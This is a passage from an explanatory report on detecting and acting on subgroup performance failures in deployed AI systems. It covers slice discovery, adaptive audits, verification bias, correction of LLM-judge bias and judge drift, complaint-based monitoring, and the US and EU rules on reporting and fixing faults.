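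These methods may be less suited to finding a faulty scanner. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that training encourages deep networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as small differences in how a machine acquires an image. If the embedding leaves out that variation, clustering can't group the affected images together, even when the variation harms the model under test. The paper proposes examining the image signal itself. An operator who has logged the scanner model and software version should also check whether a particular model or version is unusually common in a high-error group.

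### Do people draw the right conclusions?

A discovered group is only a set of cases, and someone still has to work out what they have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people do this. They showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a train or a giraffe. Each student described 12 groups, giving 180 hypotheses about where the model fails. The researchers then looked for other photographs that matched each description, and counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general. They found enough matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

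| How the software chose the photographs | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random sample of the model's errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot, another slice discovery method | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's improvement over the random sample was statistically significant. Even with Domino, about a quarter of the hypotheses were wrong. An engineer who believed a wrong hypothesis might spend months collecting data to fix a problem that did not exist.

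A clear theme didn't make a hypothesis more reliable. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a PlaneSpot or Domino group fitted the student's description, 60% of hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all groups from those methods. The three students who saw each group all gave the same explanation for only 25% of the groups.

Johnson and colleagues suspect that the software misleads people because it picks out the errors within a theme. Suppose a model misses 50 of 1,000 stop signs in snow, the same 5% error rate as in other weather. The software might show a person 20 of the missed signs, all in snow, and none of the 950 that the model detected. The person would naturally conclude that the model can't detect stop signs in snow.

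Later methods include the check this person would need. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) describes software that aims to gather every case matching a description, including those the model got right. In *LADDER* (2024), a language model proposes features that might explain the errors, and the software uses each one to compare error rates. *GH-ESD* (2025) also proposes explanations first, then tests them statistically against the errors on individual objects.

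These checks should prevent some mistakes, but there is little evidence that people now form correct hypotheses more often. Yu and colleagues measured how closely their groups matched known failures and how similar the members of each group were. Bissoto and colleagues measured accuracy gaps and how well groups matched recorded properties. Neither study tested whether people who looked at the groups reached the right conclusion, and the 2023 experiment suggests that measuring similarity within a group is a poor substitute for that test.

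### Why a discovered subgroup looks worse than it is

Even a correctly described subgroup will usually look worse than it is if the tester measures it on the cases used to find it. Suppose a search covers 100 separate subgroups of 50 cases each, and the true error rate is 10% in all of them. Each subgroup would average five errors, but some will have more by chance. The worst will typically have about 11, an error rate of 22%. A test of that subgroup alone would give a p-value of about 0.009, which looks convincing only because the test doesn't account for the other 99. On new cases from the same subgroup, the expected error rate would be 10%.

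The simple remedy is to split the data, as in SHIFT, and search for the group in one half and test it in the other. The rule for deciding which new cases belong to the group must not depend on whether the model got them wrong. Domino's original rule uses both the label and the prediction, which together reveal every error, so a group can also look bad in the second half only because the rule selects errors. The analyst can avoid this by describing the group in words, such as "scans from the old machine", and testing every case that fits the description.

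Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for the test. If a subgroup has 100 cases and a true error rate of 20%, a test at the 5% level has about an 87% chance of showing that the rate is above 10%. With 50 cases, the chance falls to about 56%.

### Chiseling

*Chiseling* (Cheng, Spector and Janson, 2025) presents a method that uses the data more efficiently. The method is designed mainly to find which people benefit from a treatment, but it also works for errors if each wrong output scores 1 and each correct one scores 0. For example, an analyst could use it to look for a subgroup with an error rate above 10%.

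1. Reveal the scores of a small random sample and use them to predict which kinds of case are likely to produce errors. Keep all the other scores hidden, and treat all the remaining cases as the candidate subgroup.
2. Remove the cases with the lowest predicted error rate from the candidate subgroup. Reveal their scores and use them to improve the predictions.
3. Repeat until the cases left seem likely to have an error rate above 10%, then test them. If the test is not significant, continue removing cases and test again.

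The analyst chooses which cases to remove from the candidate subgroup using only the scores of cases outside it. The scores inside stay hidden, so they behave like a fresh random sample from that subgroup, however complicated its boundary has become. The analyst can use any machine learning method or expert knowledge to make this choice, but can't put a removed case back.

Multiple tests must share the permitted 5% chance of a false finding. An analyst could run one test at 2% and another at 3%, since 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 4.9%. Each later test also accounts for the earlier ones having found nothing. The chance of reporting a subgroup whose true error rate is 10% or less is then at most 5%. If each case is scored 0 or 1, this limit holds for any sample size, provided the cases are independent and come from the same population. The limit concerns the subgroup's average error rate, so the system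 may still work well on some kinds of case within it.

Sample splitting is a special case of chiseling in which the analyst stops learning after the first sample. To compare methods, Cheng and colleagues scored each one by multiplying the size of the subgroup it found by how far that subgroup's average exceeded the cutoff. In simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, chiseling's best average score was 40% to 150% higher than that of the next-best method with a similar guarantee. On data from a US survey experiment about support for welfare spending, it was 32% to 141% higher. Because the score combines size and severity, these percentages don't measure how much more often chiseling detects failures. Cheng and colleagues did not test chiseling on the errors of a deployed AI system.

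### Audits in which the auditor chooses the cases

Both remedies require many cases that somebody has already scored. When scoring takes an expert's time, teams often test only 10 to 50 cases, choosing each one based on earlier results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows what such an audit can prove.

At each step, the auditor picks any subgroup that contains at least a set share of all cases, such as 5%. The auditor then draws a random case from it and scores the output. The auditor may change subgroups at any time and for any reason. Two null hypotheses compete:

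- **The model's:** every subgroup of at least the minimum size meets the standard, for example 85% accuracy.
- **The auditor's:** after a set number of steps at most, every subgroup the auditor picks will be below the standard.

The system fails the audit if the model's hypothesis is rejected and passes if the auditor's is rejected. An e-process measures the evidence against each hypothesis, so the auditor can stop as soon as either e-process reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a wrong conclusion. Running two tests requires no correction, because the hypotheses can't both be true.

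Suppose the auditor bets that accuracy is 70%. If the auditor always picks a subgroup with a true accuracy of 60%, the evidence against the hypothesis that the model meets the standard reaches 20 after roughly 19 cases. If the true accuracy is 75%, it takes about 110 cases. A failed audit shows that some large enough subgroup is below the standard, but it doesn't necessarily identify which one, since the evidence may come from several subgroups.

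Passing takes longer. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of the auditor's hypothesis can do better than chance until the auditor has used the set number of steps, which was 40 in their main experiments. After that, correct outputs count as evidence for passing. If the auditor bets on 95% accuracy, even a system that makes no mistakes needs 27 more cases to pass.

A pass shows only that this auditor's strategy did not settle on failing subgroups. Such subgroups may still exist, because a poor auditor may never look in the right place. In simulations with a known failure, auditors who followed a fixed plan often passed the faulty system. A pass would prove that every large enough subgroup meets the standard only if the strategy were certain to find a failure eventually if one existed, and the auditor had unlimited steps, which no real audit allows.

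According to the paper's abstract, 20 observations are sometimes enough, but the test conditions were favourable. The researchers used 448 science questions and simulated a system that did badly in chemistry. An auditor who already knew about the weakness in chemistry needed as few as 15 to 25 answers to show that accuracy in some subgroup was below 85%. Chemistry made up 42% of the questions, and in the most severe version the system answered only 25% to 40% of them correctly. Overall accuracy in that version could not have exceeded about 75%, so an ordinary average would also have revealed a problem.

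A more realistic test used hospital data. A language model had extracted information such as housing problems and drug use from 81 clinical notes, in 28 categories. It agreed with human experts 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% by category, and 11 categories were below the 83% standard. The auditing software started without a list of the weak categories. It scored 20 random cases first, then used the scores to choose later cases, which came increasingly from those categories.

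Auditors who write their own test cases have to be more careful about what they conclude. If an auditor invents 30 questions about a rare drug interaction and the system gets most of them wrong, the failure is real, but such questions may make up far less than 5% of what users ask.

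## What can be tested when correct answers are late, missing or unreliable?

The tests and searches described so far need somebody to score outputs correctly, which is often the hardest part of monitoring. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 39 sources in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* and named ethical concerns, scarce resources and delay as reasons hospitals lack correct answers. Monitoring only the inputs requires no correct answers but, as explained earlier, is a poor guide to performance.

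Late answers can still be good ones, but waiting for them reduces the number of usable cases. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, studied an algorithm that searches hospital records for breast cancers that have returned. Of 3,336 patients, they could score 2,503 on whether the cancer had returned within three years, but only 1,649 on whether it had returned within five. A hospital that waits five years for answers can't yet use them to check for failures on a scanner it bought last year. Meanwhile, it could use a quicker substitute, such as a second radiologist's reading, and check later how often the substitute was right.

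### When staff check only the cases the system flagged

Suppose two hospitals use the same tool to look for cancer. Each scans 2,000 patients, of whom 100 have cancer. At both hospitals the tool flags 80 of the patients with cancer and 120 healthy patients, so it misses 20% of cancers. Hospital A follows up every patient, while hospital B follows up only the patients the tool flagged.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
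|---|---|---|
| Patients followed up | 2,000 | 200 |
| Cancers found | 100 | 80 |
| Cancers found that the tool had flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 100% |

The tool appears to miss no cancers at hospital B, but 20 patients there have cancers that nobody has found. This bias, called partial verification bias, doesn't affect the share of flags that are correct, which is 40% at both hospitals.

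Hospital B can correct the comparison by also following up a random sample of unflagged patients. If it checks 180 of the 1,800, it will find two cancers on average. Each checked patient represents ten unflagged patients, so the estimate is 20 missed cancers and a sensitivity of 80 ÷ (80 + 20) = 80%. Without this weighting, pooling everyone the hospital had checked would give an apparent sensitivity of 80 ÷ 82, or 98%. In simulations of 3,000 patients, Tang and colleagues found that pooling overstated sensitivity by 13 percentage points on average and understated specificity by 38. With weighting, the average error in sensitivity was about half a percentage point.

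Individual estimates can still be far off because missed cases are rare. Hospital B has about a 12% chance of finding no cancers in its sample, which would again give an estimated sensitivity of 100%. The 95% confidence interval from Tang and colleagues' formula would then include up to 34 missed cancers, so sensitivity could be as low as 70%. Tang and colleagues also tested the method on the breast cancer records, where they already knew every answer. The true sensitivity for three-year recurrence was 63%, but 95% of the estimates based on 125 unflagged patients ranged from 45% to 87%. An operator comparing sites or scanners therefore needs a reasonably large random sample from each one.

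Tang and colleagues also tried directing some of the checks towards unflagged patients with a higher predicted risk. This reduced the error by about 4% in the most favourable simulations but gave no consistent benefit on the real records, so simple random sampling is a sensible default. Staff shouldn't choose the cases themselves, because the estimates of sensitivity became too low when simulated reviewers were slightly more likely to pick patients who had the disease.

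Analysts can sometimes correct for bias in old records in which staff made checks for other reasons. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025), a tutorial on these methods, notes that the decision to check may depend on age, gender or symptoms. If that decision depended only on recorded facts, analysts can give more weight to the kinds of patient whom staff rarely checked. Weighting cannot help hospital B until it takes a random sample, because it has no unflagged patients to weight.

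### When a warning changes the outcome

Suppose a tool warns that 100 patients are likely to return to hospital within 30 days, and 60 of them would return with usual care. Doctors give all 100 a follow-up appointment, which prevents half of the returns. 30 patients come back, so the warnings appear to be right 30% of the time instead of 60%. On another ward, where doctors ignore the same tool, the figure is still 60%. A comparison of the wards would wrongly suggest that the tool is failing on the ward where doctors act on its warnings.

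The tool's warnings could also look better than they are, because emergency staff may be more willing to readmit patients it has called high-risk (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024, *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*). Researchers call a model's influence on the outcomes it predicts performativity.

Feng and colleagues compared six ways to monitor a readmission model, combining three criteria with two sources of data. The model predicts each patient's risk with and without a follow-up appointment.

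| What the monitor checks | Requirements if doctors choose who gets an appointment | Requirements if the hospital assigns appointments at random |
|---|---|---|
| Whether enough high-risk and low-risk predictions come true overall | A preliminary study of doctors' choices; no unrecorded reasons for them that relate to the outcome; a chance of either treatment for every patient | A chance of either treatment for every patient |
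| Whether enough come true in each named subgroup | The same, plus a standard for each subgroup | The same, plus a standard for each subgroup |
| Whether predicted risks are too extreme in any subgroup | No unrecorded reasons that relate to the outcome | None beyond random assignment |

The first two criteria rely on weighting. If the hospital randomly chooses 20 of the 100 patients to receive usual care, about 12 of them will return. Counting each of the 20 as five patients gives the correct figure of 60 in 100. Without random assignment, the analyst has to estimate each patient's chance of an appointment from doctors' past choices. This fails if doctors relied on something nobody recorded, such as whether a patient lives alone. It also fails if every patient with a warning gets an appointment. Feng and colleagues note that this is more likely when the model is accurate.

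The criterion for extreme risks needs no weights, because it compares each outcome with the risk predicted for the care the patient received. If the model predicted a 60% risk of return without an appointment and 30% with one, 30 returns among 100 treated patients would match its prediction. A tool that gives only the risk under usual care can't be checked this way on treated patients.

In simulations of 12 kinds of fault, a monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect a fault that affected everyone, but one of the slowest for some other faults. It was fastest only because doctors' responses had already lowered the tool's apparent performance before the fault began. Among the monitors that adjusted for treatment, those checking for extreme risks were consistently the most likely to detect a fault. Random assignment helped detect faults affecting patients with appointments,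 who appeared less often in the ordinary data, but it slowed detection of faults affecting other patients.

Feng and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable to check for extreme risks using ordinary hospital data, which doesn't require withholding appointments from anyone. An alarm may mean only that the predicted risks were never accurate, so the hospital may first have to recalibrate the model. The simulations also assumed that doctors had no relevant unrecorded reasons for their choices, an assumption a hospital can't verify from its data.

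*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes hold-out groups, whose members receive standard care whatever the model predicts, but notes that these are difficult to arrange for models that predict readmission or death. It also describes software meant to distinguish changes caused by the model from changes with outside causes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes an experiment to test whether a model affects the outcomes it predicts, and suggests repeating it because the answer may change. A hospital can temporarily keep a new tool from affecting outcomes by hiding its warnings from doctors, as in the shadow phase of the Royal College of Radiologists' audit.

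### When an AI model does the scoring

A chatbot company can't pay people to score millions of replies, so it may use another language model as a judge. The judge makes mistakes, but the company can correct for them with a small sample of replies that people have checked.

Suppose the judge scores 10,000 replies and reports errors in 8%. People then check 100 of these replies, chosen at random, and find 12 errors where the judge had reported seven. The judge's figure was five percentage points too low in the sample, so the company adds five points to the overall figure:

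corrected error rate = 8% + (12% − 7%) = 13%

The correction removes the bias but leaves considerable uncertainty. If the judge missed seven of the 12 errors and wrongly marked two correct answers as errors, the 95% margin of error is about 5.8 points. The 100 human scores alone would give an error rate of 12% with a margin of 6.4 points, so adding the 10,000 machine scores narrows the margin only slightly. They would narrow it more if the judge agreed with people more often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a refinement called PPI++, which adjusts the weight on the machine scores to make the result as precise as possible.

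Leaving out the correction can be much worse. In a comparison of chatbots, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that when the judge was substantially biased, uncorrected 90% confidence intervals never contained the true value.

An imperfect judge also makes gaps between subgroups look smaller. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. Its score for a route is 0.6 × the true accuracy + 30%. If route A is 95% accurate and route B is 70% accurate, the judge gives them 87% and 72%, so a gap of 25 points shrinks to 15. The company can recover the true figures by reversing the calculation:

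accuracy = (judge's score + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this example, the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. The company has to estimate both rates from answers that people have scored. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers of these would give a margin of error of about eight points for route B, however many replies the judge scored.

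### Why each subgroup needs its own correction

The judge may be worse at spotting errors on one route than on another. In this example, the judge reports the same error rate on both routes, and the average correction is again five points.

| | Share of replies | Judge's error rate | Correction needed | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 90% | 8% | +3 points | 11% |
| Route B | 10% | 8% | +23 points | 31% |
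| All replies | 100% | 8% | +5 points | 13% |

If the company applied the average correction to both routes, both would appear to have a 13% error rate, and the 20-point gap would be hidden. As with other small subgroups, people need to check extra replies from route B.

Fiedler shows that a borrowed correction can badly distort a comparison between two models. The key quantity is J, the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than guessing. On a set of biology questions, one judge's J was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3, and using the same correction for both models gave a confident but wrong result about which was more accurate. Fiedler did not study subgroups, but the same calculation applies to two routes.

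A more accurate judge reduces bias but doesn't eliminate it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested whether judges changed their preference when the order of two answers was reversed. A small model did so in 32% of cases, and more accurate models in 12% to 15%. The paper still recommends reporting bias by slice. It also found that a majority vote among judges doesn't reliably improve accuracy, because they often make the same mistakes. Even correcting for bias in each subgroup may be too coarse, since *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) warns that a bias may appear only at certain levels of the judge's confidence.

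### Has the system changed, or its judge?

The supplier of an AI judge may update it without telling anyone. If scores then fall, a company using the judge can't tell from them whether its product has become worse or the judge has become stricter.

The method in *Who Drifted* uses a set of 200 old cases with human scores, called anchors. After every five new cases, the current judge scores one anchor again. The anchors and their human scores never change, so if the judge starts to score them differently, the judge must have changed. One set of e-processes tests for this, and another monitors the system's performance on each topic. If both raise an alarm, the method attributes the problem to the judge unless the alarm about the judge comes much later.

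The paper tested this on scores for assistant replies and for summaries, with 60 simulated runs for each condition.

| | Assistant replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed, but the method blamed the judge | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| A different judge model replaced the original, and the method detected it | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| The judge received stricter instructions, and the method blamed the judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
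| The system became worse, and the method blamed the system | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |

The false alarm rate of about 3% is far below that of the moving-window test described earlier. When the judge was replaced, the method never attributed the change to the system, but this test was easy in one respect, because the new judge was more lenient and the system's monitor detects only falling scores. The stricter instructions were a harder test because they lowered the scores. In half of those runs the system had also become worse, and the method is designed to report only the judge in such cases. A company that gets this result should therefore check the system again once it has a reliable judge.

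The method works poorly with too few anchors. With 50 anchors, scored once every 20 cases, it detected the replacement judge in only four of 60 runs on each dataset. After a larger artificial change in the judge, it wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs on the assistant replies. Human standards can also change, so people have to rescore the anchors from time to time.

The anchors are less suited to finding a change that affects the judge on only one topic, because the method pools them across topics. In the paper's results for the system, a single monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one of them, while separate monitors did. A company worried about a particular route could keep separate anchors for it, but would have to pay people to score more cases.

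### When the only evidence is complaints

Sometimes an operator has no scored cases, only reports from people who believe something went wrong. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) test whether a subgroup makes up a larger share of the reports than of the users. They update the evidence after each report, using a version of the betting method behind e-processes, and apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of subgroups.

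Suppose route B has 2% of users but 3.5% of complaints, so it is overrepresented by a factor of 1.75. This could mean that route B fails more often, or that its users complain more readily. To separate the two, the operator has to assume a limit on how many reports a subgroup makes per actual failure, compared with the average. If the limit for route B is 1.25 times the average, its failure rate is at least

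1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average

The operator also needs to know each subgroup's share of users, which logs can usually provide, and how readily those users complain, which can't be learned from the reports alone. If route B's users are software developers who are twice as likely as other people to report a failure, correcting for this gives 1.75 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.9, so the route may be slightly better than average. Conversely, if a route fails twice as often as the average but its users are half as likely to report each failure, its share of complaints will look normal.

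Dai and colleagues applied the method to reports of myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in the US. With the factor set at 2, their betting test identified men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241. Later studies confirmed that young men were at the greatest risk.

They also simulated complaints from mortgage applicants whom three large US lenders had turned down. They defined the harm as being refused despite a healthy level of debt, and the test compared 115 groups defined by age, sex and race. The table shows the betting test's average results with the factor set at 1.8.

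| Who was most likely to complain | Reports before the first alarm | True risk in the group identified, compared with average |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy debt levels | 16,425 | 1.98 times |
| Applicants with the worst debt levels | 4,629 | 1.76 times |

When most complaints came from people who had not suffered the harm in question, the test raised an alarm sooner but identified a less severely affected group, so a quick alarm does not mean the problem is serious.

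Dai and colleagues wrote mainly about discrimination, but they note that the same test can check safety if the groups are, for example, batches of a medicine. An online service could use server pools or software versions as the groups. The test needs only the route behind each complaint, not the text of the conversation, which would help where privacy rules limit what staff can read, as they did at Anthropic in 2025. A company running the test should count only one report per user, to keep the reports independent. Reports would also lose their independence if a popular social media post prompted many users of one product to complain.

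Complaints also can't reveal failures that users don't notice, such as a missed cancer. When a route is overrepresented among complaints, the operator should have people score a random sample of its cases, because the result won't depend on who chose to complain.

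## What makes a subgroup result a safety finding, and who must act on it?

A subgroup result becomes a safety finding when someone concludes that the system creates an unacceptable risk of harm under identifiable conditions. A test can show that a system makes more errors on one scanner or server pool, but not whether those errors endanger anyone. Somebody has to judge how severe the harm is, how many cases are exposed to the fault, whether performance fails to meet an absolute standard, and whether anyone can control the cause.

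### From an error rate to a risk

Suppose a group of hospitals finds performance gaps in two AI tools in the same month. The first tool moves head scans with signs of bleeding to the top of the radiologists' list. It misses 5% of bleeds on most scanners and 6% on one scanner model. The second tool drafts appointment letters, and 5% of its letters have formatting errors when staff use the web version, compared with 30% when they use the phone app.

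| | Head scans | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup gap | 1 point | 25 points |
| Cases exposed in a year | 2,000 bleeds | 100,000 letters |
| Extra errors in a year | 20 | 25,000 |
| Result of an error | Death or severe disability in one case in five | A minute's work to correct |
| Extra harm in a year | 4 deaths or severe disabilities | About 420 hours of work |
| Highest error rate the hospitals agreed to accept | 5% | None set |

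The extra harm is the number of exposed cases multiplied by the gap and by the chance that an error causes harm. For the head scans, this is 2,000 × 1% × 20% = 4 cases of harm. The hospitals should deal with the scanner first, even though the gap for the letters is 25 times as large.

The tool's miss rate on this scanner also exceeds the agreed limit. If the limit had been 8%, the hospitals could reasonably have treated the gap between scanners as a quality problem rather than a safety finding. A tool that missed 12% of bleeds on every scanner would exceed the limit even without a gap.

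NIST's *Measure*, part of a voluntary US guide to managing AI risk, recommends setting acceptable limits for performance and deciding how to respond if a system exceeds them. It also advises looking beyond averages for "pockets of failures" that could be damaging. Its examples of ways to break down results are race, age, gender, ethnicity, ability and region, so operators have to add categories such as scanner and server themselves.

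Whether the cause can be controlled affects how much risk is reasonable to accept, even though it doesn't change the size of the risk. If staff could stop the extra misses by changing a scanner setting in an afternoon, a month's delay would be hard to defend. If the scanner receives more patients whose bleeds are hard for any reader to see, the hospitals may decide to keep the tool and warn staff about its limits.

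### Acting before the proof is complete

By the sample-size formula given earlier, a test would need about 3,900 bleeds from the suspect scanner model for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 6%. Collecting them would take almost two years, and if the gap were real, about eight more people would die or be severely disabled in that time.

The hospitals can instead weigh the expected benefit of acting now against the drawbacks. Suppose engineers think there is a 30% chance that the gap is real, and that a real gap would cause 4 deaths or severe disabilities a year. A month's delay would then be expected to cause 0.3 × 4 ÷ 12 = 0.1 deaths or severe disabilities. If another scanner is free in the next room, it is worth sending patients there before anyone has confirmed the gap.

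Switching the tool off would be a mistake, though, because even on the suspect scanner it moves 94% of bleeds to the top of the list. Without it, those patients would wait in the normal order. Acting early is therefore not always the cautious choice. The evidence required before acting should depend on how much harm the response could do if the suspicion is wrong and how easily staff can reverse it.

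### Choosing a response

| Response | Works when | Does not work when | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back to the previous version | The fault arrived with a known update | The fault is older, or lies in equipment the operator can't restore | Old bugs return |
| Reroute cases | Another route works and has spare capacity | Every route has the fault | The other route becomes overloaded |
| Restrict use | Staff can recognise the affected cases | Nobody can tell which cases are affected | People lose the tool's benefits |
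| Change the decision threshold | The tool still ranks cases well | The tool ranks cases badly | More false positives or more misses |

Rerouting and restricting use are often the best first steps because neither requires knowing the cause. For a rollback, engineers need to know which change introduced the fault, as Anthropic's engineers eventually did in 2025. Setting a new threshold, the remedy at the mammography site, requires labelled cases from the affected source.

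Lowering the threshold also produces more false positives. Suppose the suspect scanner model takes 40,000 head scans a year, including the 2,000 with bleeds. A lower threshold brings the missed bleeds back down to 5%, but the tool now flags 8% of healthy scans instead of 5%. The hospitals catch 20 more bleeds a year but get 1,140 more false positives, or 57 for each extra bleed. Every false positive moves a healthy patient ahead of somebody who may be ill.

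Somebody needs the authority to make these decisions before a fault appears. Marcus Schabacker, head of the US patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, urges hospitals to settle this before they introduce a tool (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). The article distinguishes between overriding the tool at once, suspending it across a unit and deciding that it is safe to use again. The tolerance tests described earlier suit the last decision better than an alarm test does.

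### What the law requires

Few laws explicitly require testing by source, route or setting, but several require a company to act once it knows about a failure. The table compares four sets of rules.

| Rules | Is subgroup testing required? | Who must act on a safety finding? | When do the rules apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Yes, before sale, for some imaging tools; otherwise mostly recommended or permitted | Manufacturers; hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries | Now |
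| EU AI Act | Not explicitly, but test data must suit the setting of use | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Mostly from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US vehicle defects | Silent | Manufacturers; the regulator can order a recall | Now |
| EU product liability | Silent | Manufacturers and some other suppliers must pay compensation | To products sold after 9 December 2026 |

These rules all allow a company to do more than they require. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists advises hospitals to compare scanners, but this guidance is not law.

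### US medical devices

The clearest requirement in the table is a US regulation on "medical image analyzers", which include software that marks possible cancers on mammograms. Under 21 CFR 892.2070, the manufacturer's test data must contain enough cases from important subsets to estimate performance in each, with a confidence interval. The regulation's examples include subsets defined by how the image was acquired. But the regulation covers only certain kinds of device, and the tests take place before sale.

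After a device is sold, manufacturers and hospitals mainly have to report problems. A manufacturer that learns its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury generally has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to contribute to one if it happened again, so a scanner-specific fault can be reportable before it has hurt anyone. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. These rules do not require anyone to search for failures by subgroup.

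FDA guidance goes further but is not binding. In January 2025 the agency published a draft on AI-enabled devices that covers risks throughout a product's life (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). According to *AI as health care*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FDA expects developers to validate performance "across representative populations" and monitor devices for drift after sale. The FDA placed the final version on its "B-list" of guidance it will publish if resources permit. *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still described the document as a draft in May 2026.

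In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect and respond to a decline. The request created no new duties. In November 2026, Schabacker said that ECRI had won an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in hospitals over time. Health Data Management reports that ECRI is looking for US hospitals to take part, and that Schabacker gave no contract value, timetable or names of participants. He also said that ECRI had expanded its network for reporting device problems to cover AI. Nothing announced so far shows whether the evaluation will compare scanners or software versions.

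Repairs can need approval too. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes together with the device. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). If the plan covers new thresholds for new scanner software, the manufacturer can repair a fault like the one at the mammography site sooner.

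### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places most of its safety duties on providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or sell them under their own name. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires the data used to train and test such a system to take into account the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the provider intends people to use it. A provider that sells a tool for five makes of scanner could hardly comply with test images from only one. But the article doesn't require the provider to compare results between makes, so a provider that tests all five could still combine the results into a single average.

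*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires a system to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy throughout its life and its instructions for use to state that accuracy. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. A provider that discovers its system fails with one scanner model would therefore have to disclose the failure, even though the Act doesn't explicitly require the comparison that revealed it.

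The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data after sale, but it doesn't mention subgroups. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027, and could use that guidance to recommend breaking down results by source or setting.

A serious incident creates more urgent duties. It is a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, including discrimination law. A high error rate that has not yet harmed anyone does not qualify. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a "reasonable likelihood" that its system caused the incident, and no later than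 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first, so it can't wait for a finished statistical analysis.

The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later study of the cause. Engineers should therefore save a copy of a faulty version and its logs before rolling it back.

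Medical devices are a partial exception. Under Article 73, their providers have to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because separate EU device rules cover deaths and injuries. Those rules also require manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could make the device's risks outweigh its benefits. An increase confined to one scanner may be significant only if the manufacturer analyses that scanner separately.

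Many of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 10, 13 and 15 until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It also postponed until those dates the rule that deployers, the organisations that use a system, must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

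It is less clear whether Articles 72 and 73 apply yet. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists them as applying since 2 August 2026, because the amendments gave them no new date. That is a fair reading of the timetable, but the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed. Systems sold before the new dates also remain outside the Act unless their design changes significantly afterwards. For both reasons, few providers can probably be held to either article yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, in late July 2026 several countries had still not appointed the necessary authorities, and the Commission had not published its final guidance on serious incidents.

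Under the exemption for older systems, a provider that sells the first copy of a tool before the relevant date can keep selling the same design afterwards. A private hospital could buy such a tool in 2029 and connect it to a new scanner without bringing the tool under the Act. A major redesign to fix a fault would end the exemption, which may give some providers a reason to prefer a minor repair. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

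### US vehicles

US law defines motor vehicle safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and of death or injury if an accident happens. A manufacturer that decides a vehicle has a safety-related defect must notify NHTSA, the road-safety agency, within five working days. It must also tell owners and offer a free remedy. NHTSA can investigate and order a recall if the manufacturer does not act.

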